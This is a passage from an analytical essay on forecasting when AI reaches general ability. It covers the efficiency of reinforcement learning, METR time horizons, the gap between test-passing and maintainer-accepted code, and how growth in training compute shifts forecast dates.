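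Better methods could also change the slope. Epoch AI points out that the best method in Khatri and colleagues' experiments improved more than twice as fast as an older one on comparable tests. A slope twice as steep would cut Ord's factor of 10,000 to 100. Those experiments were much smaller than OpenAI's, so the same gain may not appear at that larger scale.

A reader of *How well does RL scale?* (2025), an online version of Ord's argument, objected that extra thinking eventually stops helping and that RL raises the level at which this happens, so GPT-5 with unlimited time would still be far better than GPT-4 with unlimited time. Ord replied that he thinks most of the benefit of RL comes from letting models make good use of longer reasoning, but that companies then have to pay for that reasoning every time somebody uses the model. Epoch AI thinks this expense is temporary, because the cost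 of reaching a given level of ability seems to fall five- to tenfold a year.

The reader's objection matters more for the difficulty ratio than the argument about costs does. If a model can't do a task however long it thinks, inference compute can't replace RL on that task. Ord's figure applies only to tasks where both help, and competition maths is one of the easiest kinds of task to check. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen sharply since he made his forecast, but companies publish too little about their training to show how much of the rise came from RL.

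### One bit at the end of a long task

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord had already proposed a reason for the poor returns. He uses *bits* to measure how much each kind of training can teach a model. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A model that already predicts text well learns less than that from each token, and Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model writes a whole attempt before it learns anything, and then learns at most 1 bit.

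| Training | Tokens per reward or prediction | Most that a model can learn per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1 | about 3 bits |
| RL on long reasoning problems | 10,000 | 0.0001 bits |
| RL on tasks that take a person an hour or two | about 1 million | 0.000001 bits |

By these figures, RL on the longest tasks offers about 3 million times less information per token than pretraining. And an attempt provides a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1 in 100, it provides about 0.08 bits on average, because the model nearly always fails and each failure adds little information.

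This is another form of the long-horizon problem in Cotra's forecast. A month-long project that ends in a pass or a fail would give the model at most one bit of information.

A second reader pointed out a gap in the argument. If RL were always 10,000 times less efficient than pretraining, a model would need 10,000 times more compute to reach each score, but each further tenfold increase in compute would still bring the same gain. The argument explains the smaller gains only if RL becomes less efficient as training goes on. Ord agreed that his explanation didn't quite fit, and they partly fixed it together.

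During the training of DeepSeek's R1, the average attempt grew steadily from about 500 to 9,000 tokens. If attempts lengthen in proportion to the number made so far, total compute grows with the square of that number. A hundred times more compute then allows only ten times as many attempts, which would halve the slope. The reader guessed that RL needs about 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude as pretraining, rather than the three times that Ord's estimates imply. He suggested that developers could recover some of the loss by controlling the length of attempts.

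Some bits are also more useful than others, as Ord acknowledges. It is nearly always useful to know whether an attempt succeeded, but rarely useful to know the exact wording of a stranger's online comment. If a pretrained model already knows 16 equally plausible ways to approach a problem, picking the best one takes only 4 bits. This may be why RL has achieved so much with so little information. It also suggests that RL will do much worse when none of the approaches in the model's training text works.

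Richer feedback could help. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes rewarding final results as a weak signal that takes little computing power, and notes that a second model can score the steps along the way but needs computing power of its own.

Ord suspects that the lack of information will mainly limit breadth. GPT-3 and GPT-4 picked up abilities that nobody had trained them for, because the internet covers thousands of subjects their developers never had in mind, whereas RL covers only the tasks that developers choose. Cheng and colleagues' results give this some support. Training on maths always improved performance in maths, but its effect on other subjects varied. When two models trained on the same problems, often one got better at another subject while the other got worse. If skills don't transfer reliably, each new kind of work may need its own training.

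### What a training task costs to build

Each kind of work also needs its own environments. For a language model that writes software, an environment might be a programming task, a computer to attempt it on, and tests to check the result. Go needs only one environment, with short rules, while a model that has to do many kinds of office work may need thousands.

Greenblatt estimates that training on one hard programming task costs $10 to $1,000 in compute, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to $1 each. He thinks a company could reasonably spend a similar amount on building the task. OpenAI was on course to spend perhaps $30 billion in 2025, so he considered a billion dollars for training environments plausible. That would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, which pays for about an hour of a software engineer's time, or 100,000 at $10,000 each.

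Any difficulty ratio used to forecast a date should include these costs, but a ratio measured in compute leaves them out. If a profession takes 10,000 environments that each cost $1,000 to build and $1,000 in compute, the total is $20 million, and a compute forecast would include only half of it. Companies can lower the cost by reusing environments for several models, but an environment stops being useful once the model nearly always succeeds in it. Khatri and colleagues got better results by dropping every problem that their model had solved at least 90% of the time. Developers therefore need a steady supply of tasks that are hard enough to teach the model something and easy enough for it to succeed sometimes.

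Greenblatt doubts some people's prediction that AI progress would speed up suddenly once companies replaced their early, poor-quality environments with good ones. He thinks better environments already drove much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so further improvements help keep the existing trend going. Spending more on environments also takes money and staff from other work that was probably almost as useful.

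AI systems could also build environments for one another, which might accelerate progress. Greenblatt expects this to happen gradually, because systems will be able to help people build mediocre environments well before they can build good ones alone. He guessed that building good ones alone would require at least 80% reliability on tasks that take a person 24 hours, which he expected in about three years. By April 2026, the best model on record had reached that reliability on tasks that take a person an hour and a half, a length that would have to double four times to reach 24 hours.

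His argument is a good reason not to expect a jump, though he acknowledges that it can't rule one out. It depends on a trend in software tasks that a program can check. It doesn't show how quickly anyone could build environments for teaching or management, where writing the test may be harder than doing the work.

### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, think the field has relied too much on human data. In their 2025 essay "Era of Experience," they argue that learning from experience must take the lead again. A system can learn from text what people already know, but to go further it has to find out for itself which of its ideas work.

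Results from games support both sides. AlphaGo Zero surpassed its predecessors without training on human games, but AlphaStar was far weaker without them. Much real work resembles StarCraft II more than Go, because a beginner is unlikely to find a good strategy by chance. Human examples may therefore matter most early in training, and less once a system can succeed without them. Ord also accepts that RL has a record of passing human level, the point where imitation tends to slow down.

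Silver has since left Google DeepMind to pursue a stronger version of the idea. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he was starting a London company called Ineffable Intelligence. Sovereign AI (2026), a UK government body, announced in April that it was investing. Huang and Lin, writing for Sequoia, another investor, explain in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers everything through its own experience, from basic movement to new science, without pretraining or imitation. The chip maker NVIDIA is working with it on the computing infrastructure. Sovereign AI, Sequoia and NVIDIA all have an interest in the company's success, so their announcements are evidence of its plans but not that the plans will work.

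A superlearner would bring back the difficulty ratio of 2018, because it would again start from nothing. Its developers would have to solve the one-in-a-trillion problem without human text, probably by building an environment in which simple successes lead gradually to harder ones. Huang and Lin call this "a world built to teach it". If the company can build such a world, its system might do best on problems beyond human knowledge. Until then, the effort needed to build it is a large and unknown part of the ratio.

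### What pretraining leaves in the ratio

For tasks that people have described well in writing, pretraining removes most of the search for a first success. That search can be the largest part of the difficulty ratio, because the number of attempts needed multiplies with every step that a beginner would have to guess.

The saving isn't free. Ord puts the pretraining of recent models at about 10^25 FLOP, some 60 times OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero. But a developer pays for pretraining once and can use the result for every task:

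> total compute = pretraining + RL for each kind of task

If each kind of task needs RL worth 4% of the pretraining compute, training for 25 kinds doubles the total compute. A single multiplier from Go to the real world doesn't separate the pretraining compute from the RL compute for each kind of task. Two forecasters could agree about how hard each task is but still disagree about the total because only one expects skills to transfer between tasks.

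Pretraining helps least when the text doesn't contain the knowledge a task requires. Nobody has written down the solution to an open scientific problem, and people find it hard to put a physical skill such as kneading dough into words. Pretraining also can't make slow results, such as a harvest, arrive sooner. And if no program can tell good work from bad, a model may succeed half the time and still have no reward to learn from.

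## How much harder real work is than automatically scored tests

Most *benchmarks*, the fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare AI models, consist of problems that a program can mark, because paying people to judge the answers is much more expensive. Training on verifiable rewards has the same limitation. Many forecasters now start from benchmark results instead of the difficulty of learning Go, so they need a multiplier for how much harder ordinary work is than the benchmark. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the nature of this gap as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

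The usual starting point is the *time horizon*, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. This differs from Cotra's effective horizon length.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It estimates the rest. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

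> chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h ÷ 4^(1/β).

A 2026 analysis by METR gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so β is roughly 0.6. With a curve that shallow, a task must be ten times shorter for the success rate to rise from 50% to 80%.

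Horizons are measured in human time, so a forecaster can use them to compare very different kinds of task. If a model has a one-hour horizon on one kind and a one-minute horizon on another, the gap is 60-fold. Converting a gap like this into a difficulty ratio in training compute depends on how horizons grow with compute. If they grow in direct proportion to compute, closing a 12-fold gap takes 12 times as much, but if they grow with its square root, it takes 144 times as much. Better methods also lengthen horizons, so the compute needed in practice could be lower.

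### What a time horizon doesn't show

A January 2026 METR note by a main contributor to the original time-horizon paper describes how people misread the measure. A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person four hours, not to how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish such tasks much faster. Nor does it mean that a company can hand over every task shorter than four hours, because some work is only worth automating if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones among them.

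A 50% success rate can also include a lot of variation between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The numbers are imprecise, too. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty. When METR excluded public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about seven. The human times are also noisy, since only about 80% of attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's estimated true length. Measurement error could easily explain a twofold gap between two kinds of work, but probably not a fiftyfold one.

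The people METR pays also start with no background in the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could complete in two hours. Someone who already knows the code might need much less time. The tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take months involve working with other people.

### From software to screens and coffee

METR later applied the same method to other fields. Horizons in maths were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were poor at perceiving what was on the screen. The January note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

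Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives a similar example. On OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, people scored about 73% and took a median of 112 seconds, while the best systems at the time scored a little over 40%. Newer models may well have narrowed this gap.

These gaps depend on human strengths as well as machine weaknesses. People read a screen easily because they have evolved to see and have practiced seeing all their lives. A 100-fold gap in horizons therefore doesn't mean the model needs 100 times more training, since one improvement in its vision might remove most of the gap.

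METR also rated its own tasks for *messiness*, or how much they share the untidy features of real work. Models did worse on the messier tasks. In the discussion of *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025), a critique of the measure, one reader objects that none of METR's tasks is very messy. Another replies that performance improved at a similar rate on the more and the less messy tasks. Even so, METR's tasks range only from tidy to slightly less tidy, so it is risky to extend that result to work like managing a team.

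### Code that passes the tests

Programming allows a more direct comparison, because people can review the same work that automated tests have already scored. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 requests for changes to two large open-source projects. The changes had taken people 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time.

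METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's solutions and judged that none could be *merged*, or added to the project, without further work. Only four of the 15 had passed the automatic tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function that the automatic tests had missed.

None of the 15 solutions was ready, but with so small a sample the true success rate could be as high as 18%. Counting only ready solutions also doesn't show how much of the work the agent had done. METR estimated that a person could fix each of the four solutions that passed the tests in 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the whole job took. A company might find such an agent useful long before it could do the job alone.

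METR's follow-up, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), was larger and used better judges. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real requests to open-source projects. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

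The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had accepted, and approved 68% of them, so some rejections reflect disagreement between reviewers. METR adjusted for this by treating 68% as a perfect score. Even so, the models' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below their pass rate on the tests, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed.

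Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a change after the maintainers object, so METR doesn't conclude that models are incapable of writing acceptable code. The changes were also small, averaging about 17 lines in the human versions, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study.

METR's curve can convert a gap in percentage points into a gap in horizons. Suppose a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks and the maintainers accept its code on 36%. The horizon for acceptable code is then about a fifth as long as the horizon for passing code if β is 0.6, and more than a third as long if β is 1. Nobody measured β for these tasks, so this is only a rough estimate.

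OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because models had increasingly met some of the material in training, as it explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). This contamination can raise scores without any gain in ability. Tests can also lower scores by rejecting correct solutions that differ from the one they were written for, as OpenAI warns in *Separating signal from noise*. METR looked for this in 27 tasks and found only one where the tests had rejected a change that maintainers would have accepted, so overly strict tests probably don't alter METR's result much.

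### Inside OpenAI

OpenAI has begun to publish how often AI agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam highlights a less impressive result from the same report. On tasks a person could do in under 15 minutes, the agents succeeded without help 86% of the time. He puts their 80% horizon at roughly 15 minutes. Both descriptions can be true, because an agent that sometimes completes a task of several days under a person's direction may still fail one short task in five when working alone.

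METR estimated an 80% horizon of about three hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. That is 12 times as long as 15 minutes, but the ratio is weak evidence that real research is 12 times harder than METR's tasks. Naam partly acknowledges this when he says that the comparison isn't like for like.

The two figures are for different companies' models, and OpenAI's covers whichever models its researchers used between January and July. They also differ in what counts as success, since METR's program marks a finished answer while OpenAI counts how often an agent completed a task without human intervention. A researcher might step in when an agent would eventually have succeeded, or might give it a task that is ambiguous or impossible.

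The human times could account for even more of the difference. Naam's later essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions an estimate that an expert in a particular field could be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR uses. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, a task listed at 15 minutes might take one of METR's contractors two and a half hours. That would explain almost the whole factor of 12, even if the work is no harder for the model.

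The later essay, from November, reports larger gaps. After adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He finds that METR's trend implies horizons 33 and 41 times longer. But he infers these horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many benchmarks, using the rule that five more points double the horizon. The rise from 12 to 33 compares a measured horizon with an inferred one, so it can't show how fast the gap is growing.

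The gap also varies across types of research work. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, also from November, gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds figures for broader categories, from 69% for communication to 43% for building research infrastructure. Some of these differences may reflect how long the tasks are.

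### Is human time a measure of difficulty?

*The “Length” of “Horizons”* questions whether hours can measure the difficulty of very different tasks on one scale. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to get through the Northwest Passage, but that doesn't make the voyage 60% as difficult as the discovery. Digging a canal by hand, factoring an enormous number and persuading a hostile politician are also hard in different ways.

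It also argues that benchmarks select the wrong problems. An automatic test can be written only if somebody knows in advance what a correct answer looks like. Problems of this kind tend to be easier than those where nobody knows, and AI companies can train their models on them. METR's January note largely accepts the point about training. It says that to avoid any overestimate of real performance, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than those the companies train on, which is hard.

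Some readers defended the time horizon as an observed regularity. Scaling laws also lack a full theoretical explanation, but people use them to predict the results of larger training runs. Horizons have grown exponentially in several fields, though their lengths differ from field to field.

METR's definition of a task also excludes some of the stranger counterexamples. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. By the same reasoning, digging a canal by hand is mostly a short task repeated many times. Shannon's discovery is a much better counterexample, because nobody could have divided it among many people like this.

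The defence is convincing for the rate of progress within one field. A trend can be steady even if an hour of one task is somewhat harder than an hour of another, provided the mix of tasks stays similar. The defence is less convincing for comparing software with management, because that comparison depends on an hour-long task being roughly as hard in one field as in the other. In its own analysis, METR calls human time a very imperfect proxy for how hard a task is for a model.

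There is evidence against the measure even within software. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, and a job's price should roughly follow the hours it takes. But OpenAI found that price didn't correlate with a model's success rate, and METR's January note says its author doesn't know why.

One reader suggested using Elo ratings, with tasks and agents as opponents. An agent wins if it solves the task and loses if it doesn't. This would rank tasks without timing anyone, but a task that every agent fails would have no upper limit on its rating, and those are the tasks whose ratings matter most for forecasting AGI.

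### A fixed delay or a slower climb

A constant gap matters less to a forecast than its size suggests. If time horizons double every six months, which is close to METR's long-run trend, a 12-fold gap means that AI reaches a given horizon on real work about 22 months after reaching it on the benchmark, because a factor of 12 is about 3.6 doublings. The table applies the same calculation to the other gaps.

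| Comparison | Gap in horizons | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Maths and METR's software tasks | Close to 1 | Little or none |
| Acceptable code and code that passes tests (rough conversion) | 3 to 5 | 9 to 14 months |
| OpenAI's research tasks and METR's suite | 12 | 22 months |
| Visual computer use and METR's software tasks | 40 to 100 | 32 to 40 months |

A growing gap also changes the slope of the forecast. Suppose the benchmark horizon starts at three hours, the real-work horizon starts at 15 minutes, and the target is 167 hours, a month of full-time work. If both horizons double every six months, the gap stays constant, and the benchmark horizon reaches the target in 35 months and the real-work horizon in 56. If the real-work horizon doubles only once a year, it takes 113 months, and each further doubling of the target puts it another six months behind the benchmark horizon.

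The gap between automatically scored tests and real work may widen if companies mostly train on work that a program can mark, because models should then improve faster at that kind of work than at everything else. But METR's 2025 study suggests that language models might learn to judge documentation or code quality well enough to provide a reward, in which case the gap need not widen. The agent in that study had already made some progress on those goals.

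METR's 2026 study offers weak evidence of a growing gap. The share of changes that maintainers would accept rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1 points.

A constant gap in horizons can also look as if it is growing when it is measured in percentage points. The oldest model passed the tests on about 32% of the tasks and the newest on 66%. Under the rough conversion used earlier, a constant fivefold gap in horizons predicts acceptance rates of about 15% and 42%. The difference between passing and acceptance would therefore grow from 17 to 24 points in little more than a year. That increase could account for more than half of the 9.6 points.

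OpenAI's figures cover real tasks over seven months. The first two rows below come from its November report, and the other two come from fitting METR's curve to those figures, using typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
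| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 18 months |

The 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks seems to have grown about as fast as horizons on METR's suite. Those have doubled every six or seven months over the long run, and about every three and a half months in the nine months after the original paper. The 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks hardly moved. Naam likewise finds that it grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would imply.

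The 80% horizon is fragile because it relies on extending the curve to tasks much shorter than the ones in the table. Changing October's 35% by two points in either direction moves the 80% horizon to anywhere between 10 and 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon stays a little over two hours. According to Infobae (2026), OpenAI also warned that part of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate.

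The data suggest that the gap between real work and automatically scored tests is roughly constant at a 50% success rate. At 80%, much thinner evidence suggests that the gap is growing. One possible reason is that models sometimes fail even very easy tasks. If those failures persist while models improve at long tasks, the 50% horizon can grow faster than the 80% horizon. The wait for AI that can work unsupervised would then be longer than the wait for AI that succeeds half the time.

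## How far the ratio moves the forecast date

The difficulty ratio (D) delays a forecast based on compute much as a constant gap in time horizons delays one based on benchmarks, but forecasters count tenfold increases in training compute instead of doublings. The delay depends on how fast the largest training runs are growing, so the same ratio can add little time at one growth rate and decades at another.

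### The date formula

If the largest training run grows at a steady rate, the forecast date is:

> t = t₀ + log₁₀(required compute ÷ present compute) ÷ g

Here t₀ is the date of the largest run so far, and g is the number of orders of magnitude by which the record grows each year. The logarithm is the number of factors of ten by which the record must still grow, and dividing by g converts that number to years. In Carey's version of the forecast, D is a ratio between amounts of experience, and the required compute is proportional to D, so each factor of ten in D moves the forecast date back by 1/g years.

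| What grows | Growth per year | Years added by a factor of ten in D | Years added by a factor of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs, 2012–2018 | 10.8 times | 0.97 | 6 |
| Training runs of leading language models | 5 times | 1.4 | 9 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 2.5 | 15 |
| Hardware performance for a fixed budget | 1.4 times | 6.8 | 41 |

The first rate is Carey's, and the next two come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The last is an assumed rate for a scenario in which spending stops rising and only the hardware improves, and it falls within Carey's range for how fast computation gets cheaper.

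Two people could agree that D is a million and still give dates 35 years apart, because one expects the 2018 trend to continue and the other expects only better hardware.

### Dates for four values of the ratio

The dates in this example illustrate the arithmetic and are not a published forecast. The example starts from Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its training used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and still listed it as the largest known run in September 2026. The compute required is Carey's figure of 9 × 10^27 FLOP for running a simulated brain through 285 years of Go, multiplied by D. The example assumes that the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold each year until July 2030. The table shows three possibilities for growth after that.

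| D (in experience) | Required compute (FLOP) | Growth stays at 5 times | Growth falls to 2.5 times | Growth falls to 1.4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 × 10^27 | Spring 2027 | Spring 2027 | Spring 2027 |
| 100 | 9 × 10^29 | Early 2030 | Early 2030 | Early 2030 |
| 10,000 | 9 × 10^31 | Early 2033 | Late 2034 | Mid-2042 |
| 1,000,000 | 9 × 10^33 | Late 2035 | Late 2039 | Spring 2056 |

With D at 100, the requirement is 1,800 times Grok 4's compute, or 3.26 orders of magnitude more. At 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, that takes 4.7 years, so the date falls just before the slowdown. With D at 10,000, the requirement rises to 5.26 orders of magnitude. Five years of fast growth add 3.49, and the remaining 1.76 take another twelve years if only hardware improves.

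In the last column, raising D from 1 to 100 delays the forecast date by about three years, but raising it from 10,000 to a million, also a factor of 100, delays it by nearly fourteen. A forecaster who is unsure whether D is 10,000 or a million therefore can't say within a decade when AGI becomes affordable.

The forecast date also depends on the starting level of compute, which is uncertain. If the record for training compute had kept growing fivefold each year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 6.5 times Grok 4's level by September 2026. Companies may have trained a model with that much compute without publishing enough for anyone to tell. Epoch AI labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 "speculative", and its range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, spans a factor of about nine.

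But the record may really have stalled. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies were putting a lot of their compute into experiments to find better training methods. If nobody beat Grok 4 before September 2026, and fast growth resumed then but still ended in July 2030, the last column's date for a D of 100 would move from early 2030 to mid-2034, and its date for 10,000 from 2042 to 2048. Fourteen months of missing growth would delay these dates by four to six years, because it would have to be made up at the slower rate after July 2030.

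### Why growth might slow

OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their computing power faster than the world has, partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI points out that this can't go on indefinitely, because once the top companies hold most of that compute, their supply can grow only about as fast as chip production. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

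Companies have also been training models for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. It thinks overall growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, although developers could respond by using more chips. Chip production showed little sign of slowing by late 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of that year.

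*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how a slowdown in compute growth would affect METR's time horizon. It assumes that a model's horizon depends on its training compute and its algorithms, and that finding better algorithms depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments. Compute and horizons both grew at roughly constant rates between 2019 and 2025. Under these assumptions, horizon growth must be proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth would halve horizon growth.

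The researchers tested part of this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. Horizons should rise with compute in a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, although the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. They don't consider the result decisive because they had only two families to test.

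Under OpenAI's spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028, and the model predicts a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The 80% horizon lags behind the 50% horizon, so more of its growth happens during the slow period. A larger D has the same effect in the worked example.

### Better algorithms shorten the delay

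The worked example counts only physical compute. But researchers also find ways to get the same result from fewer operations, so many forecasts use *effective compute*. In Tom Davidson's 2023 framework for Open Philanthropy, this is physical compute multiplied by a measure of how good the software is. If 2025 software needs a tenth as many operations as 2020 software did, each operation run in 2025 counts as ten run in 2020.

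A common estimate is that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. With physical compute growing fivefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses the same figure for a typical year of AI progress.

The table shows how long it takes to cover a factor of 100 in D if growth in physical compute slows from 5x to 1.4x a year.

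| What happens to algorithms | Before the slowdown | After the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | 2.9 years | 13.7 years |
| Three times better each year throughout | 1.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Progress slows in proportion to compute growth | 1.7 years | 8.1 years |

The last row uses Whitfill and his colleagues' assumption about algorithms. With D at a million, the worked example then gives 2036 instead of 2056, or 2032 if algorithms keep improving at their old rate. D should matter far less to a forecaster who expects researchers to keep finding better methods without much more compute for experiments.

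The rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) contrasts the usual estimate of threefold a year, which relies on data from 2012 to 2023, with a rate of 16 to 60 times a year for models released between 2023 and 2025. At the higher rates, and with physical compute still growing fivefold a year, a factor of 100 would take about a year or less. But catch-up progress measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's ability falls, and the compute needed to reach an ability for the first time may fall much more slowly.

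Forecasters who include algorithmic progress also have to avoid counting it twice. D has to describe the training needed with the starting year's methods. Someone who lowers D because they expect better methods, and also uses effective compute for g, will get a date that is too early.

### What reaching Carey's childhood milestone tests

Carey's lower milestone, simulating a brain for eighteen years, takes 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Training Grok 4 used almost 90% of that. The shortfall is well within the uncertainty of both figures, so training runs have more or less reached the milestone.

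Training runs took much longer to reach this milestone than the 2018 trend implied. Carey calculated that the largest run would reach it in about 3.4 years, around the end of 2021. Grok 4 came out more than three and a half years after that. The whole delay comes from slower growth in training runs, because D stays at 0.06 in this milestone. On the 2018 trend, D would have had to be wrong by nearly four orders of magnitude to move the date as far.

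Carey's claim about what this much compute could achieve assumes a learning algorithm as good as a child's. Grok 4 doesn't have one, so reaching the milestone doesn't test his claim. Transformer notes that evaluators didn't find Grok 4 much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, despite its larger pretraining dataset. Some people suspect Grok 4 lacked other companies' improvements to the training method.

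Grok 4 clearly seems to fall short of an eighteen-year-old's general ability to learn, so the result sets a minimum for D with the methods of 2025. D must be above 0.06 at Carey's median brain estimate, and above about 1,900 at Moravec's. The training run therefore rules out very little or quite a lot, depending on the brain estimate.

### Does the ratio dominate the uncertainty?

People sometimes say that the difficulty ratio dominates this kind of forecast. One way to test this is to calculate how much of the *variance* in the required compute comes from D. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of how far a quantity typically lies from its average. On a logarithmic scale, the brain estimate and D add together, and if they are independent their variances add too:

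> share due to D = σ_D² ÷ (σ_D² + σ_B²)

Here σ_D and σ_B are the standard deviations of D and of the brain's compute, both in orders of magnitude. Suppose σ_D is 2, so a forecaster is about two-thirds confident that D is within a factor of 100 of their central estimate. If σ_B is 1.5, D accounts for 64% of the variance. If σ_B is 3, D accounts for 31%, and the brain's compute accounts for the rest.

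Carey's sources support either value of σ_B, depending on which estimates a forecaster accepts. The full collection spans 11.5 orders of magnitude. Treating that as a 95% range, which covers about four standard deviations, gives a σ_B of 2.9. A forecaster who accepts only the estimates between Moravec's and the median gets a range of 4.5 orders of magnitude and a σ_B of 1.1, so D accounts for about three-quarters of the variance. But nobody has measured σ_D, so these percentages only show what follows from a forecaster's stated uncertainty.

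Estimates of D and of the brain's computation may not be independent. Someone who believes the brain does little computation may conclude that today's algorithms are a long way from the brain's, and pick a higher D to explain why AGI hasn't arrived. If the two estimates have standard deviations of 2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude, their total uncertainty is 2.5 orders of magnitude when they are independent. A correlation of −0.5 reduces it to 1.8, because errors in one estimate partly offset errors in the other.

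The date also depends on growth, and the share of uncertainty due to growth depends on D. In the worked example, fixing D at 10,000 still leaves dates from 2033 to 2042, while fixing it at 100 leaves a single date, because growth slows too late to affect it.

#### A forecast with a spread for every input

A 2023 forecast by Epoch AI gives a probability distribution for the required compute, spending, hardware and algorithms. Instead of naming a difficulty ratio, it uses the length at which an expert judge can reliably tell AI writing from human work. Epoch AI chose scientific papers as its example because an AI that could produce them would probably transform the economy.

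The forecast uses a scaling law that relates a model's prediction error to its size and training data. As models improve, the gap between their text and human text shrinks, and a judge needs more text to notice it. If the amount of text needed is inversely proportional to the gap, the law's exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 imply that the compute required to fool a judge grows as the amount of text to the power of about 6.5. Fooling a judge over ten times as much text then takes about three million times as much compute.

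Epoch AI gives an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for the necessary length and separately allows for human judges being slower than ideal ones. Together, these produce a standard deviation of about seven orders of magnitude in compute. Epoch AI then narrows this to about five because its method overestimates the requirement. A rough calculation from the other stated ranges puts uncertainty about algorithmic progress at only about two orders of magnitude after ten years. On this forecast, the difficulty of the task therefore accounts for more than four-fifths of the combined variance.

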